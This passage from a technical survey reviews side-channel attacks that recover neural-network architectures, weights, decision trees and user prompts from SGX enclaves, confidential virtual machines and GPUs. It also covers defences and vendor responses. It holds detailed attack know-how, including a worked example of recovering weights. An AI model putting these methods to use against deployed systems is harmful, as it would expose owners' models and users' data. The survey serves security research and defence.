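| Convolution: number of filters | 96% | 89% | 83% |
| Convolution: filter size | 98–99% | 100% | 92% |
| Convolution: output size | 98–99% | 88% | 88% |
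| Convolution: stride | 96% | – | 88% |
| Convolution: padding | 96% | 88% | 83% |
| Dense layer: output size | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Max pooling: window size and stride | 71% | 58% | 72% |
| Average pooling: window size and stride | – | 88% | 83% |

The overall averages are higher than many of these figures because they include the number and types of layers, which DLS almost always got right. For ONNX Runtime, the settings alone average about 84%.

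The attack was weakest on max pooling in all three libraries. In Darknet, several functions contain loops that depend on a convolution's output size, so the attacker can correct an error in one by looking at another. Only one function does max pooling, so the attacker cannot make the same correction there. Park and colleagues chose the sizes from a predefined list whose length they do not give. If the list was short, 58% might not be much better than guessing.

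An attacker may be able to correct some of these errors. A pooling layer with a stride of 2 halves the width of its input, which affects the loop counts in the next convolution. The attacker could use those counts to check the stride, though not always the window size.

Recognising functions was the most reliable stage. The average Darknet trace contained about four million timings, and in 87 of the 100 traces the attack assigned every one to the right function. Twelve others had fewer than ten errors each, and the last had about 570. Park and colleagues reduced the errors in that trace by using the address of each instruction, but a real attacker would not have these addresses, because the processor exposes them only for enclaves in debug mode.

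The same generator produced the random targets and the training networks, using 24 predefined combinations of layers, so the results could look better than they would for a company's own design. As a harder test, Park and colleagues tried two published networks that did not fit any of those combinations. For LeNet, which has two convolutional and three dense layers, DLS got every layer type right but made mistakes in the settings of one convolutional layer and one pooling layer. For VGG-7, which has four convolutional and three dense layers, its only error was one activation function.

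Even a perfect result would leave out part of some architectures. DLS can detect a shortcut, but the settings that Park and colleagues tried to recover do not include the earlier layer it comes from. In a network with many shortcuts, the attacker would have to find this out another way.

Still, DLS narrows an architecture much further than the earlier attacks. Duddu and colleagues estimated only the number of layers from the total running time, and Cache Telepathy left at least 16 candidates for VGG-16. DLS produces one candidate with a few likely errors. Because DLS can count individual passes through a loop, it should also work well on small layers, which were difficult for Cache Telepathy.

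### Using the recovered architecture to fool the model

Park and colleagues then tested whether a recovered architecture helps with evasion. An attacker can make a network misclassify an image by slightly changing every pixel in the direction that most increases the network's error. Calculating that direction requires the weights, which DLS does not recover. The attacker can instead train a substitute network, calculate the changes for it and hope that they also fool the target. This tends to work better when the two networks are similar.

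Park and colleagues made such changes to 500 images from Fashion-MNIST, a public collection of clothing pictures. They used the architecture recovered by DLS, four well-known architectures and 50 models they describe as "randomly initialized", which presumably means random architectures.

| Substitute | Pictures that fooled LeNet | Pictures that fooled VGG-7 |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 34.0% | 41.6% |
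| MobileNet | 2.0% | 43.4% |
| Random models | 33.9% | 46.3% |
| Recovered by DLS | 57.8% | 83.4% |
| ResNet50 | 4.0% | 39.6% |
| VGG-16 | 32.0% | 46.0% |

With 500 pictures, chance could explain differences of a few percentage points but not the gaps of 24 and 37 points between DLS and the random models. DLS achieved its LeNet result despite mistakes in two of the network's layers, so an approximate architecture can evidently be good enough.

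The comparison probably overstates how much an attacker gains from DLS. The figure for the random models appears to be an average, and an attacker who can query the target could try all 50 and keep the one that fools it most often. Park and colleagues do not report how well the best random model did. They also used Fashion-MNIST for both training and testing, while a real attacker might not have data so similar to the target's.

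### How realistic are the assumptions?

DLS assumes that the attacker controls the operating system. This is a lot of access, but SGX is meant to protect against attackers who have it.

The attacker must also know which library and version the model uses, and have a copy of the program inside the enclave. This is easy for MLCapsule, because users are supposed to be able to inspect the enclave's code. Keeping only the list of layers secret would not help, since DLS infers that list from how the published code runs.

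Hiding all the code would make the attack harder. The attacker could still guess the library, since popular ones are open source, but might not be able to reproduce the exact program. Someone has to repeat the manual parts of the analysis for each new version of a library, and the most laborious part is working out which loops depend on which sizes. Park and colleagues did not test compiled networks like those DeepCache targets. DLS might work less well on these because it relies on different networks calling the same functions.

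The attack's other assumptions matter less. Park and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the size of the input picture, which anyone who uses the model has to know, and that the picture is square. To reduce noise, they reserved a processor core for the enclave and fixed the processor's frequency, which any host can do. The attack needs about 50 runs of the model. That is 5% of MLCapsule's example limit of 1,000 queries, and it would cost 7.5 cents at $1.50 per 1,000 queries.

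Network size is a more serious limit. If each step takes about 9,000 cycles, as in the paper's illustration, four million steps take at least 12 seconds on the 2.9 GHz test processor, and 50 runs take about ten minutes. One VGG-16 layer with 256 filters and a 56 × 56 output needs about 925 million multiplications. Even if each instruction did eight at once, stepping through that layer would take six minutes, or five hours for 50 runs.

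An attacker could save time by skipping most of the multiplications. *SGX-Step* can also use the page tables to start single-stepping only when the enclave reaches a chosen function. Park and colleagues did not test this on large networks, so it is unclear how much accuracy an attacker would lose.

The researchers attacked only image classifiers built mainly from convolutions. They argue that DLS would also work on other kinds of network, such as recurrent networks and autoencoders, because these also run different functions for different layers. That is plausible, but they have no measurements for these networks, and they do not discuss the transformers behind today's language models.

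The researchers also did not test an enclave that uses AEX-Notify. They expect this Intel extension to disrupt the attack and recommend it to developers, but Dutly and colleagues used interrupt counting to extract a signing key from an enclave that used it.

### Other kinds of enclave

Park and colleagues argue that the attack is not specific to SGX. The analysis starts from a list of timings, so in principle it works wherever a host can collect one. They cite research that achieved single-stepping on other hardware, including *SEV-Step* (Wilke, Wichelmann and colleagues, 2023) on AMD's confidential virtual machines. They say *SEV-Step* also showed that instruction times remain distinguishable there.

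However, Park and colleagues measured DLS only on SGX, on a single model of desktop processor. On other hardware, an attacker would need new training data, and the different noise could make the results better or worse. *TrEEStealer* (Sander, Rabich and colleagues, 2026) provides some independent evidence that newer server hardware has the same general weakness. Sander, Rabich and colleagues extracted decision trees, which classify an input through a series of yes-or-no tests, from SGX on current Xeon 6 processors and from AMD SEV by observing which way the program went at each test.

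## When timing and execution order reveal weights as well as architecture

The attacks described so far recover sizes. Weights are harder to recover, because multiplying by 0.3 normally takes the same instructions and the same time as multiplying by 0.7.

Timing and execution order can reveal weights as well as architecture in two cases. Software may take a different path depending on a value, and some processors calculate faster with certain values. A developer can remove the first kind of leak by rewriting the code, but the second comes from the hardware.

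### Seeing which path a program takes

A host can often tell which path an enclave's code takes by watching which memory pages it uses. *Controlled-Channel Attacks* (Xu, Cui and Peinado, 2015) gives the example of a program with different welcome messages for men and women, each produced by its own function. If the functions are on different pages, a hostile operating system can tell from the page faults described earlier which one ran, and therefore the user's sex. Xu and colleagues call this a controlled-channel attack because the attacker controls the events that reveal the secret.

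Xu and colleagues used the attack to recover whole text documents and the outlines of JPEG pictures from single runs of ordinary programs on Haven and InkTag, two systems designed to shield programs from the operating system. The attack does not measure time, and there is no noise to average out.

The host sees only which page the program uses, not the address within it. If two functions share a page, the host can often tell them apart by the sequence of two or three pages used before the call. This method fails when all the possible paths stay on one page. *CopyCat* (2020) added single-stepping, which also lets the host count the instructions the enclave executes between page accesses, so it can distinguish paths of different lengths even on the same page.

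### From an activation function to a weight

In *Activation Functions Considered Harmful*, Spielman, Oswald and colleagues (2025) used page accesses and instruction counts to recover weights from an SGX enclave. Each neuron in a neural network adds a constant, the bias, to its weighted inputs and passes the sum to its activation function. Several common activation functions, including sigmoid and tanh, calculate the exponential eˣ.

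The exponential function in SGX's standard library has 11 possible paths. If *x* is above about 88.72, the result is too large for a 32-bit number, and the function returns after 17 instructions. If *x* is below about −103.97, the result is too small, and the function returns after 18. For most values in between, it does a full calculation, which takes more instructions. By counting instructions, the host can therefore tell which side of a threshold the neuron's sum fell on.

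Suppose a neuron has one input *x*, an unknown weight *w* and an unknown bias *b*. With invented numbers, the attack would go like this:

1. The attacker sends a large positive input. If the result is too large, *w* is positive, and if it is too small, *w* is negative. If neither happens, the attacker multiplies the input by ten and tries again. Here, *w* turns out to be positive.
2. The attacker looks for the input at which the sum crosses the upper threshold, halving the range with each query. The search ends at 177.24336, so 177.24336*w* + *b* = 88.72168.
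3. The same search with negative inputs finds the lower threshold at −208.144, so −208.144*w* + *b* = −103.972.
4. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 385.38736*w* = 192.69368. The weight is 0.5 and the bias is 0.1.

A neuron with 11 inputs has 12 unknowns (11 weights and a bias), so the attacker needs 12 equations from different combinations of inputs. The equations cannot all use the same threshold. If each had 88.72168 on the right-hand side, weights of zero and a bias of 88.72168 would satisfy all of them.

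### How many weights the attack recovered

Spielman and colleagues tested the attack on a network that predicts insurance costs from 11 inputs. It ran in an enclave using TensorFlow Lite Micro, a library for very small devices. The first layer had 100 neurons with the exponential as their activation function, and therefore 1,200 weights and biases. The attack recovered all of them, with a precision that depended on the number of search steps:

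| Search steps | Average error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.84 | 786 |
| 15 | 0.27 | 156 |
| 20 | 0.008 | 4.5 |
| 25 | 0.0005 | 0.26 |
| 55 | 0.0004 | 0.15 |

The paper describes the average error after 20 steps as less than 1%, so its error figures appear to be fractions of the true values. If so, the worst estimate was off by 450% after 20 steps and by 15% after 55. Spielman and colleagues suspect the cause is numerical problems in neurons with very small weights. Using three extra equations per neuron reduced the largest error by 28% at 25 steps.

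Each search step takes one query. For 100 neurons with 12 equations each, the search takes 66,000 queries at 55 steps per equation, or 24,000 at 20 steps, plus a small number for the first stage. In a log printed in the paper, 1,439 runs took 953 seconds. At that rate, 66,000 queries would take about 12 hours. They would cost $99 at $1.50 per 1,000 queries, the price MLCapsule uses for comparison. MLCapsule's example limit of 1,000 queries would stop a 20-step attack after about four neurons, unless the user could roll back the counter.

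Spielman and colleagues compare their attack, which does not use the model's answers, with attacks that use only those answers. For simple classifiers, those attacks need around 100 queries per parameter and also need the output probabilities.

The exponential alone is not a very realistic activation function, so they also attacked a small network with sigmoid neurons, trained to multiply two numbers. This time the leak was in TensorFlow Lite's own code for the sigmoid. For sums above about 16.6, the code returns 1 without calling the exponential function, and for sums below −9 it uses a simpler formula. The attack recovered the first layer with an average error of 0.002 after 25 steps.

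The attack only partly worked on the second layer. An attacker who knows the first layer's weights can calculate which inputs would produce a desired signal for the next layer. But a sigmoid's output is always between 0 and 1, which is usually too small to push the next neuron's sum past a distant threshold. The exponential function has six other thresholds between about −1.04 and 1.04, but the paths there are symmetrical around zero, so the attacker cannot tell from them whether the sum is positive or negative. For one second-layer neuron with five unknowns, Spielman and colleagues collected 35 incomplete equations but could not solve for the weights. They suggest fixing the known weights in a copy of the network and training the rest on the target's outputs, but did not test this.

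The attacker must also know the enclave's code and the network's architecture. MLCapsule lets the user read the code, and an attack like DNN Latency Sequencing could reveal the architecture. The attack also requires sending the network numbers of any size, which is harder because many image classifiers rescale their inputs first and a language model accepts only tokens from a fixed list.

### Which libraries are affected

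Spielman and colleagues also checked whether the activation functions in popular libraries take different paths for different inputs:

| Library | ReLU | Exponential | Sigmoid | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | No | – | Yes | Not with AVX |
| TensorFlow on a CPU | No | No | No | No |
| TensorFlow Lite | No | Yes | No | No |
| TensorFlow Lite Micro in SGX, optimised | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
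| TensorFlow Lite Micro in SGX, unoptimised | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, is common in language models. PyTorch's version is safe from this attack if it uses AVX, a set of Intel instructions that process several numbers at once. AVX code tends to avoid branches because they slow it down. However, PyTorch first checks whether the processor supports AVX, and in an enclave it typically gets this information from the operating system. A hostile host could falsely report that AVX is unavailable, and PyTorch would then use a version with branches.

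The ReLU results depend on the compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions. With optimisation on, it produced code without branches. With optimisation off, the same source code took different paths for positive and negative sums. ReLU has only one threshold, at zero, so this branch would reveal a neuron's weights and bias only relative to each other. Spielman and colleagues point out that the optimised version is safe only by accident.

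One recommended defense is to rewrite the model's functions so that branches and memory accesses do not depend on the input, as cryptographic libraries do. Giving every branch the same number of instructions would not be enough, because *Frontal Attack* (2020) showed that a host can tell two branches apart even if they contain identical instructions.

Limiting the size of inputs or the number of queries would make the attack harder. Intel's AEX-Notify extension is meant to stop attackers from counting instructions exactly, but it does not hide page faults. If TensorFlow Lite's sigmoid code and the exponential function are on different pages, page faults alone would show whether a sum was above 16.6.

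### Decision trees

The branches in a decision tree are the model itself, unlike those in a neural network's activation function, which are a detail of the software. Each node in the tree compares one feature of the input with a threshold and sends the input left or right. Training determines which feature each node tests, the threshold it uses and how the nodes are connected. A host who sees which way an input goes at each node is therefore observing the model's secret structure in use.

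TrEEStealer, the attack by Sander and colleagues, reconstructs the tree from these left and right turns. In one example, the first feature ranges from 2 to 7 and the second from −2 to 3. The attacker starts with the highest values, (7, 3), and sees the input go left at the first node. Changing the first feature to 2 makes it go right, so this node tests the first feature. The attacker then tries 4.5, 3.25, 2.625 and 2.938 in turn. The input goes left at 4.5 and 3.25 and right at 2.625 and 2.938, so the threshold lies between 2.938 and 3.25. The attacker takes the midpoint, 3.094, as the threshold and moves on to the next node.

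Both versions of the attack observe the branches a program takes and do not rely on its running time. On SGX, Sander and colleagues recover the processor's branch history, a record of the last 194 branches taken, which the processor uses to predict the next one. This record survives when the enclave exits. The attacker cannot read it directly, but can work out its contents by counting how often the processor mispredicts the attacker's own branches. On AMD SEV, the host single-steps the virtual machine and reads performance counters that show whether the virtual machine has just taken a branch.

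Sander and colleagues tested the reconstruction method on ten trees with 17 to 469 nodes. Reconstruction took 55 to 20,632 queries, and every copy gave the same predictions as the original on the test data. An older attack that used only the model's answers matched at best 54% of the predictions of a tree trained on diabetes data.

These results come from testing the reconstruction method separately from the enclave attacks. The SGX version can follow a path through at most eleven nodes because leaving the enclave fills much of the branch history. Six of the ten trees are deeper than that. Sander and colleagues expect that a known extension would remove this limit.

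The attack also depends on how the developer compiled the software. On SGX, it works only if the compiled code contains a particular pattern of jumps. Sander and colleagues found this pattern in debug builds of OpenCV, a popular image-processing library, but in none of the release builds they tested, although one of those release builds was vulnerable on AMD SEV. In mlpack, another library, one compiler removed the branch entirely when optimisation was on. A more dependable fix is to evaluate every node of the tree for every input, using code without branches.

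### THOR: timing that depends on the weights

*THOR* (Dizani, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that does use running time. It targets Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX), a unit for multiplying matrices that Intel has built into its Xeon server processors since the fourth generation. Dizani and colleagues found that AMX works faster when the matrices contain zeros. A program with 1,000 AMX multiplications took an average of 54,005 processor cycles with no zeros, 45,953 when half the values were zero and 38,747 when all were. They suspect that the hardware skips some of the work for zeros.

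The attacker in THOR is a program without special privileges that runs on the same server as the model, sends it inputs and times the responses. A non-zero input slows the calculation only when the corresponding weight is also non-zero.

Suppose a layer has four weights, and only the first and third are non-zero. The attacker sends a random pattern of zeros and ones, then the opposite pattern. The input (1, 0, 1, 0) takes longer than (0, 1, 0, 1), because both of its ones meet non-zero weights. The inputs (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) take about the same time, so the attacker ignores that pair. In every pair with a clear difference, the slower input has ones in the first and third positions. The second and fourth positions of the slower inputs contain a one only about half the time, which shows that their weights are zero.

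Dizani and colleagues used this method on a single-layer network with 64 weights. After five minutes they had correctly classified 60% of the weights as zero or non-zero, and after 50 minutes they had classified all of them. At that rate, about 77 weights per hour, classifying the nearly 17 million weights in MLCapsule's 4096 × 4096 dense layer would take about 25 years.

The attack does not reveal the value of any non-zero weight. Many trained networks also have few weights that are exactly zero, unless the developer has deliberately removed unimportant ones. The timing difference is large enough to measure only when the AMX unit has been idle and has entered a power-saving state, so a server under constant load might not leak at all.

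Dizani and colleagues did not report running the attack against an enclave. They allow for a victim that uses SGX, and argue that SGX does not change how long AMX takes. *GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025), by several of the same researchers, provides some support for this. It reports that AMX takes up to 20,000 extra cycles to wake from its power-saving states, and that this delay is visible even when AMX runs inside an SGX enclave. The delay shows whether a program has recently used AMX. This can reveal which expert a mixture-of-experts model used, but not the model's weights.

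### Leaks that rewriting the code does not remove

The software that THOR attacks executes the same instructions in the same order whatever the weights are, so the methods that protect activation functions and decision trees would not help. Intel's *Data Operand Independent Timing Instruction Set Architecture (ISA) Guidance* (2022) tells developers of cryptographic software to choose instructions whose timing does not depend on the data. For a neural network, that would mean giving up AMX, which, according to Kalyanapu and colleagues, makes AI workloads run up to ten times faster than on the previous generation of processors.

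Dizani and colleagues suggest keeping the AMX unit out of its power-saving states, either all the time or whenever an enclave is running. This would increase power consumption by 2.6% to 12.3%. Intel could make the change by updating the processor's internal code, or developers could make it in software. A June 2024 firmware update from Lenovo blocked the most serious forms of GATEBLEED, but THOR still worked on a server with that update installed.

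Asher, Dizani and colleagues (2026), in *FEATUREBLEED*, measured similar timing effects beyond AMX, with Intel's AVX instructions and on an NVIDIA A100 GPU. They used the timings to infer private information that a service adds to a user's request, such as a patient's surgical procedure, and did not try to recover weights. With ten possible procedures, they identified the right one 61% of the time on AMX and 70% on the GPU. Intel and NVIDIA confirmed the findings, said they could not guarantee privacy against such attacks and recommended defences in software.

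Removing branches can still leave a hardware leak. The branch-free version of ReLU uses a comparison instruction whose running time may vary, according to Spielman and colleagues. They also describe an earlier attack by Gongye, Fei and Wahl, which exploited the slower handling of extremely small numbers on some processors. With precise timings for each layer, the attack could recover a full model in certain cases. Dizani and colleagues report that AMX does not have this weakness.

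### Recovering the weights of larger models

None of these attacks comes close to recovering all the weights of a large neural network. At 20 queries per parameter, the method of Spielman and colleagues would take 160 billion queries for a model with 8 billion parameters, even if it worked on every layer.

Research on power consumption, a different side channel, suggests that depth is a general obstacle. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) simulated an attacker with perfect, noise-free measurements. The attacker needed fewer than ten measurements to recover an AES encryption key, but could need more than 150,000 for even simple neural networks. One reason is that when a network adds a small product to a large running total, rounding may leave the total unchanged, so several different weights can produce the same result. Another is that the numbers in a network's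 deeper layers tend to vary less from input to input, which gives the attacker less to compare.

Approximate copies were much easier to make. Qaiss and colleagues needed 5,000 measurements to copy an eight-layer network to roughly its original accuracy and 20,000 for the 11-layer VGG-11. For ResNet-18, 200,000 were not enough. With realistic noise, the first layer alone took more than ten million measurements.

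Adnan Siraj Rakin, who researches such attacks at Binghamton University, wrote on the blog Computer Architecture Today in 2026 that no existing side channel can reliably recover the weights of models with billions of parameters. He argues that attackers should instead try to train a model that behaves like the original, and that coarse information, such as how many weights are zero, could help them do so. THOR provides such information, but Dizani and colleagues did not test whether it makes a model easier to copy.

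## Confidential virtual machines and GPUs: the current hardware for large models

An SGX enclave on a recent Xeon server can hold a large model, but it has no protected connection to the GPU that a large language model needs. Companies therefore run the software for such models in a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD server processor, and do most of the computation on an NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode. NVIDIA introduced this mode in its Hopper GPUs, which include the H100 and H200, and kept it in the newer Blackwell GPUs.

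### How the two parts work together

Developers can run existing software in a confidential virtual machine without splitting the program into the two parts that SGX requires. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the host does not have. As with SGX, the host controls scheduling and interrupts.

As Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) explain in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, the weights and inputs must be in plaintext in the GPU's own memory while it uses them, because a GPU has to work on unencrypted data. Confidential mode protects them by blocking the host's access to a region of that memory. It also hides most of the control registers that a host normally uses to configure the GPU. When Gu and colleagues read the whole register space of an H100 as a hostile host would, 99.78% of the reads returned zero. However, 1,042 locations still returned values, and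 NVIDIA has not published what they contain.

The host can tap the connection between the virtual machine and the GPU, so the virtual machine encrypts data before putting it in a staging buffer, an area of ordinary memory that both sides can reach. The GPU fetches the data and decrypts it inside its protected region. Results return the same way. On Blackwell servers, confidential mode can also encrypt the traffic between GPUs that share a model.

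### Releasing the key to the weights

The model's owner encrypts the weights and keeps the key on a server called a key broker. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* and *EnclaveX* describe similar ways of releasing the key. With an Intel processor, the procedure goes roughly like this:

1. As the virtual machine starts, the hardware records hashes of its firmware and operating system. A separate enclave supplied by Intel signs this record.
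2. Software in the virtual machine sends the GPU a random number. The GPU returns a signed report containing this number and hashes of its firmware and settings.
3. A verifier checks that the GPU's certificates lead back to NVIDIA, that NVIDIA has not revoked them, and that the hashes match NVIDIA's reference values.
4. The key broker compares the results for both parts with the owner's policy. If they match, it sends the key to the virtual machine.
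5. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and transfers them to the GPU over the encrypted connection.

In the *EnclaveX* tests, attesting the virtual machine and an H200 took 1.16 seconds in total, although the researchers had to leave out some checks. Attestation normally happens once, at start-up, so it does not slow down individual queries.

Attestation may not keep out the people who manage the virtual machine. Many companies run programs across many servers using Kubernetes, whose administrators can open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine. *EnclaveX* therefore attests the model's program separately and gives the key only to that program. It also disables the operating system's functions for copying out a program's memory.

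### Protecting a model from the customer who hosts it

In September 2026, the confidential computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for AI companies whose customers insist on running a model on their own infrastructure. Imran Siddique of OPAQUE says that confidential AI has so far protected the customer from the model, whereas the new standard "protects the model from the customer". MLCapsule addressed the same problem for PCs.

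Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes how the standard controls access to the key that decrypts a model's weights. The program that needs the weights requests a single-use challenge from a key broker. The hardware then produces an attestation that binds together the challenge, a measurement of the running program and a key for encrypting the broker's reply. If the broker accepts the attestation, it sends the decryption key for the weights, encrypted so that only this run of the program can read it. The challenge prevents a customer from reusing an old attestation.

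The owner can also withdraw access if the agreed conditions change. This presumably only prevents future releases of the key, because a running program already has the weights in memory.

The standard is still a developer preview. OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an H100 and on Intel and AMD servers in two commercial clouds. The public demonstration does not confirm this, because it runs in an ordinary Python program with synthetic attestation evidence. The 91 public tests check the protocol's logic but skip the GPU's cryptographic verification. More fundamentally, the broker cannot tell a genuine signature from one an attacker made with a key extracted from the hardware.

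Controlling who gets the key also has no effect on timing channels. The customer in this arrangement is the host, so the party the standard is meant to guard against can use any timing channel open to a host.

### What confidential mode costs

Measured slowdowns range from under 1% to more than 60%, mostly depending on the software and the workload. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, compared the same server with and without protection. They work for Confidential.ai, which presumably has an interest in a low figure, but they also report the unfavourable results:

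| Workload on B200 GPUs | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| One GPU, software adapted to confidential mode | under 1% |
| Four GPUs, 229-billion-parameter model | about 1.5% |
| Eight GPUs, same model | about 3% |
| One GPU, unmodified software | 35–39% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

The computation itself is hardly any slower. Most of the extra time on a single GPU comes from launches, the commands the CPU sends to start each operation. A launch took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it.

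Asad and Grunseid wrote a small program that imitates a 36-layer language model. It launches 181 GPU operations to produce each token for a batch of eight requests. Confidential mode increased the time for this step from 2.64 to 6.36 milliseconds. They then recorded the 181 operations as a single unit, called a CUDA graph, which the GPU can replay after one launch. With the graph, the step took 2.50 milliseconds without confidential mode and 2.59 with it.

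This probably explains much of the difference between their results and those in *EnclaveX*, which reports throughput overheads of 35% to 63% for an 8-billion-parameter model on an H200. The overhead was smallest with large batches, which give the GPU more work per launch. The two tests also used different GPUs and software, so launches may not be the only reason.

Moving data to the GPU is slower too, because a single processor core does the encryption for each GPU. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 gigabytes per second, so 100 gigabytes of weights take about ten seconds to load. That matters little for a server that loads one model and keeps it. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) reports that an H100 that kept swapping models in and out had 45% to 70% higher throughput without confidential mode.

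NVIDIA's own measurements are close to the better independent ones. It found that, with adapted software, confidential mode reduced the throughput of a 397-billion-parameter model on B300 GPUs by 1.0% to 7.5%.

### What the manufacturers say about side channels

Intel left enclave developers to deal with side channels in SGX, and manufacturers take much the same position on the newer hardware. According to *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026), most deployments don't try to defend against side channels from shared processor hardware. Application developers therefore have to deal with the leaks themselves, but they lack practical tools even for measuring them.

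In October 2024, after researchers had attacked SEV using the processor's performance counters, AMD said that SEV does not protect these counters, according to SecurityWeek. NVIDIA lists the threats its reference design covers and several risks it does not, such as flaws in the application and operators who shut the model down. Neither list includes side channels.

Asad and Grunseid report that NVIDIA's confidential mode restricts the GPU's fine-grained event timers to guard against timing attacks. The restriction is narrow, since NVIDIA describes software that uses a different GPU timer in this mode to choose the fastest version of each operation. It also doesn't affect the host, which has a separate clock.

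### Single-stepping a confidential virtual machine

Intel TDX has a built-in defence against single-stepping. The TDX module, a layer of trusted software between the hypervisor and the virtual machine, checks how soon each interrupt arrives. Wilke and colleagues explain in *SEV-Step* that the defence is triggered if an interrupt comes within about 4,000 cycles of the virtual machine resuming. The module then lets the virtual machine execute a small, random number of further instructions before returning control to the host. A host that does not know how many instructions have run cannot time them individually.

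AMD SEV has no trusted layer in that position. Wilke and colleagues knew of no countermeasure when they single-stepped it in 2023, and *Obelix* (2025) reports that nobody had yet proposed one.

Wilke, Sieck and Eisenbarth soon found a way around each half of Intel's defence in *TDXdown* (2024). They first slowed the processor so much that even one instruction took longer than the threshold, so the interrupts no longer seemed early and the module did not react. Their second technique, StumbleStepping, works while the defence is active. Dutly and colleagues explain that the module's extra instructions leave traces in the cache, from which the host can tell exactly how many have run. The attackers recovered cryptographic signing keys.

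Intel rated the single-stepping flaw as low in severity (2.5) and improved the detection in version 1.5.06 of the module. According to heise online's *Researchers discover vulnerabilities in Intel's Trust Domain Extensions*, Intel did not plan to fix StumbleStepping and referred developers to its guidance on secure programming. In its announcement *TDXDown* (2024), Intel described the defence as one of several layers and said the researchers' findings concerned attacks on existing weaknesses in cryptographic software. That response does not help protect a neural network, because DNN Latency Sequencing exploits ordinary loops with no programming error.

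The new version stopped all the single-stepping attacks known at the time. In *TDXploit* (2025), Rauscher, Wilke and colleagues exploited a flaw in the defence to make single-stepping possible again, with a reported reliability of more than 99.99%.

DNN Latency Sequencing would still work only on a model that runs on the CPU. When the model runs on a GPU, single-stepping shows only what the CPU does, such as preparing the input and launching operations.

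A language model's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, usually runs on the processor and looks up pieces of text in a table. *OTRO* (2026) describes how the TDXRay attack uses TDX's memory-management functions and the cache to find which 64-byte line of the table the tokenizer reads. The attack reconstructed users' prompts with over 90% similarity, even though the memory stayed encrypted. It did not try to recover the model's architecture.

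### What the host could learn from the GPU's traffic

Before confidential mode existed, researchers reconstructed neural networks by tapping the connection between processor and GPU. Encryption now hides the contents of that traffic, but the host can still see the staging buffers and when they change.

Gu and colleagues examined an H100 with confidential mode on. They found that the driver encrypts its commands to the GPU's control processor but leaves the headers in plaintext, so a host can see when the driver sends commands and how many are waiting. They also timed 4,394 small memory transfers. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes all took about the same time, but those of 4,096 bytes took much longer, so a host might be able to infer a transfer's size from how long it takes. They recommend making these times constant or adding noise. They did not try to learn anything about a model.

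Gu and colleagues could also only make informed guesses about how NVIDIA's CUDA software protects the traffic that matters most for a model's architecture, because the software is closed-source. It sends the weights to the GPU and starts each operation.

An attacker could use the number of launches to work out a model's depth. The imitation model that Asad and Grunseid tested makes five launches per layer and one more at the end. A host who knew this and counted 181 launches between two tokens could calculate that the model has (181 − 1) / 5 = 36 layers. Recording the whole step as one CUDA graph would remove this clue and most of the slowdown.

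The GPU has to send each new token back through a staging buffer. A host that could recognise these transfers could time every decoding step without network delay, and so get cleaner measurements than a caller could.

No one appears to have published an attempt to recover the architecture of a model running on a GPU in confidential mode. Researchers cannot inspect much of the software involved, so the lack of a successful attack is only weak evidence that the model's architecture is safe.

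### Other customers on the same server

A caller can still estimate a model's size from response times, as NightVision does. A confidential virtual machine typically has a whole GPU to itself, so another customer's program on the same server has fewer opportunities to observe the model than it would on a shared GPU. The two customers may still share the server's main memory.

*A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, November 2026) showed that sharing a server's main memory can be enough for a timing attack. The attacker rents one GPU and repeatedly times reads from a buffer in main memory. When a model on another GPU writes to main memory through the same memory controller, the attacker's reads take slightly longer. How much longer depends mainly on how many different memory pages the model's GPU writes to.

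Song and colleagues used this to estimate the length of a language model's answers. Longer answers keep the GPU busy longer, so the slow reads last longer too. The estimated and true lengths had a rank correlation of 0.99 when the researchers set the length of each answer, and 0.71 to 0.80 when the model decided when to stop. These figures cover only cases where the attack detected where one request ended and the next began. In tests on the three larger models, it did this in six of nine runs.

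The same signal sometimes showed whether the model had refused a request, because some models refuse in a sentence or two. This worked in two of three runs with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model but could not work with Mistral-7B, which answered most of the forbidden requests at full length.

The attack works only if the model writes to main memory steadily, for example because some of its weights do not fit on the GPU, and the memory system is under load, which the attacker can create. The researchers detected nothing when they tried it on vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, running with software that moves stored results to main memory in short bursts. Putting the two customers on different memory controllers almost eliminated the signal.

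Song and colleagues did not try to recover a model's architecture. How long an answer takes depends on the number of tokens and the time per token, so an attacker has to know the time per token to work out the answer's length. An attacker who knew the length could estimate the time per token, but anyone who can send the model requests can measure it more easily.

They used separate processes, containers or user accounts to represent the customers and do not mention confidential mode, so the GPUs apparently ran without it. Confidential mode might weaken the signal, because it sends data through staging buffers, and transfers through such a buffer produced no measurable effect in their tests. Nobody has tested whether the result carries over to confidential mode.

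Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026), in *PAGE404*, came closer to revealing an architecture. They attacked NVIDIA's GH200, which combines a processor and a GPU in one module, and placed the spy program and the model in separate hardware partitions of the GPU. The spy program measured how long the shared driver took to move its data into GPU memory. The pattern of delays differs between models because the driver is also busy with the model's work. Trained on 20 known language models, the attack identified which one was running with up to 94% accuracy. When it was trained on one cloud provider's machine and tested on another's, its accuracy was 72%, compared with 5% for guessing.

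An attacker who identifies a published model can also look up its architecture. The method would not reveal a company's unpublished design, since the attacker would have no recordings of it. NVIDIA replied that it does not consider the leak a security issue, partly because the information is coarse. The attack does not apply directly to the deployment described here. The GH200 has an Arm processor, which supports neither Intel TDX nor AMD SEV-SNP, and a confidential virtual machine runs its own copy of the GPU driver.

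### Failures that do not involve timing

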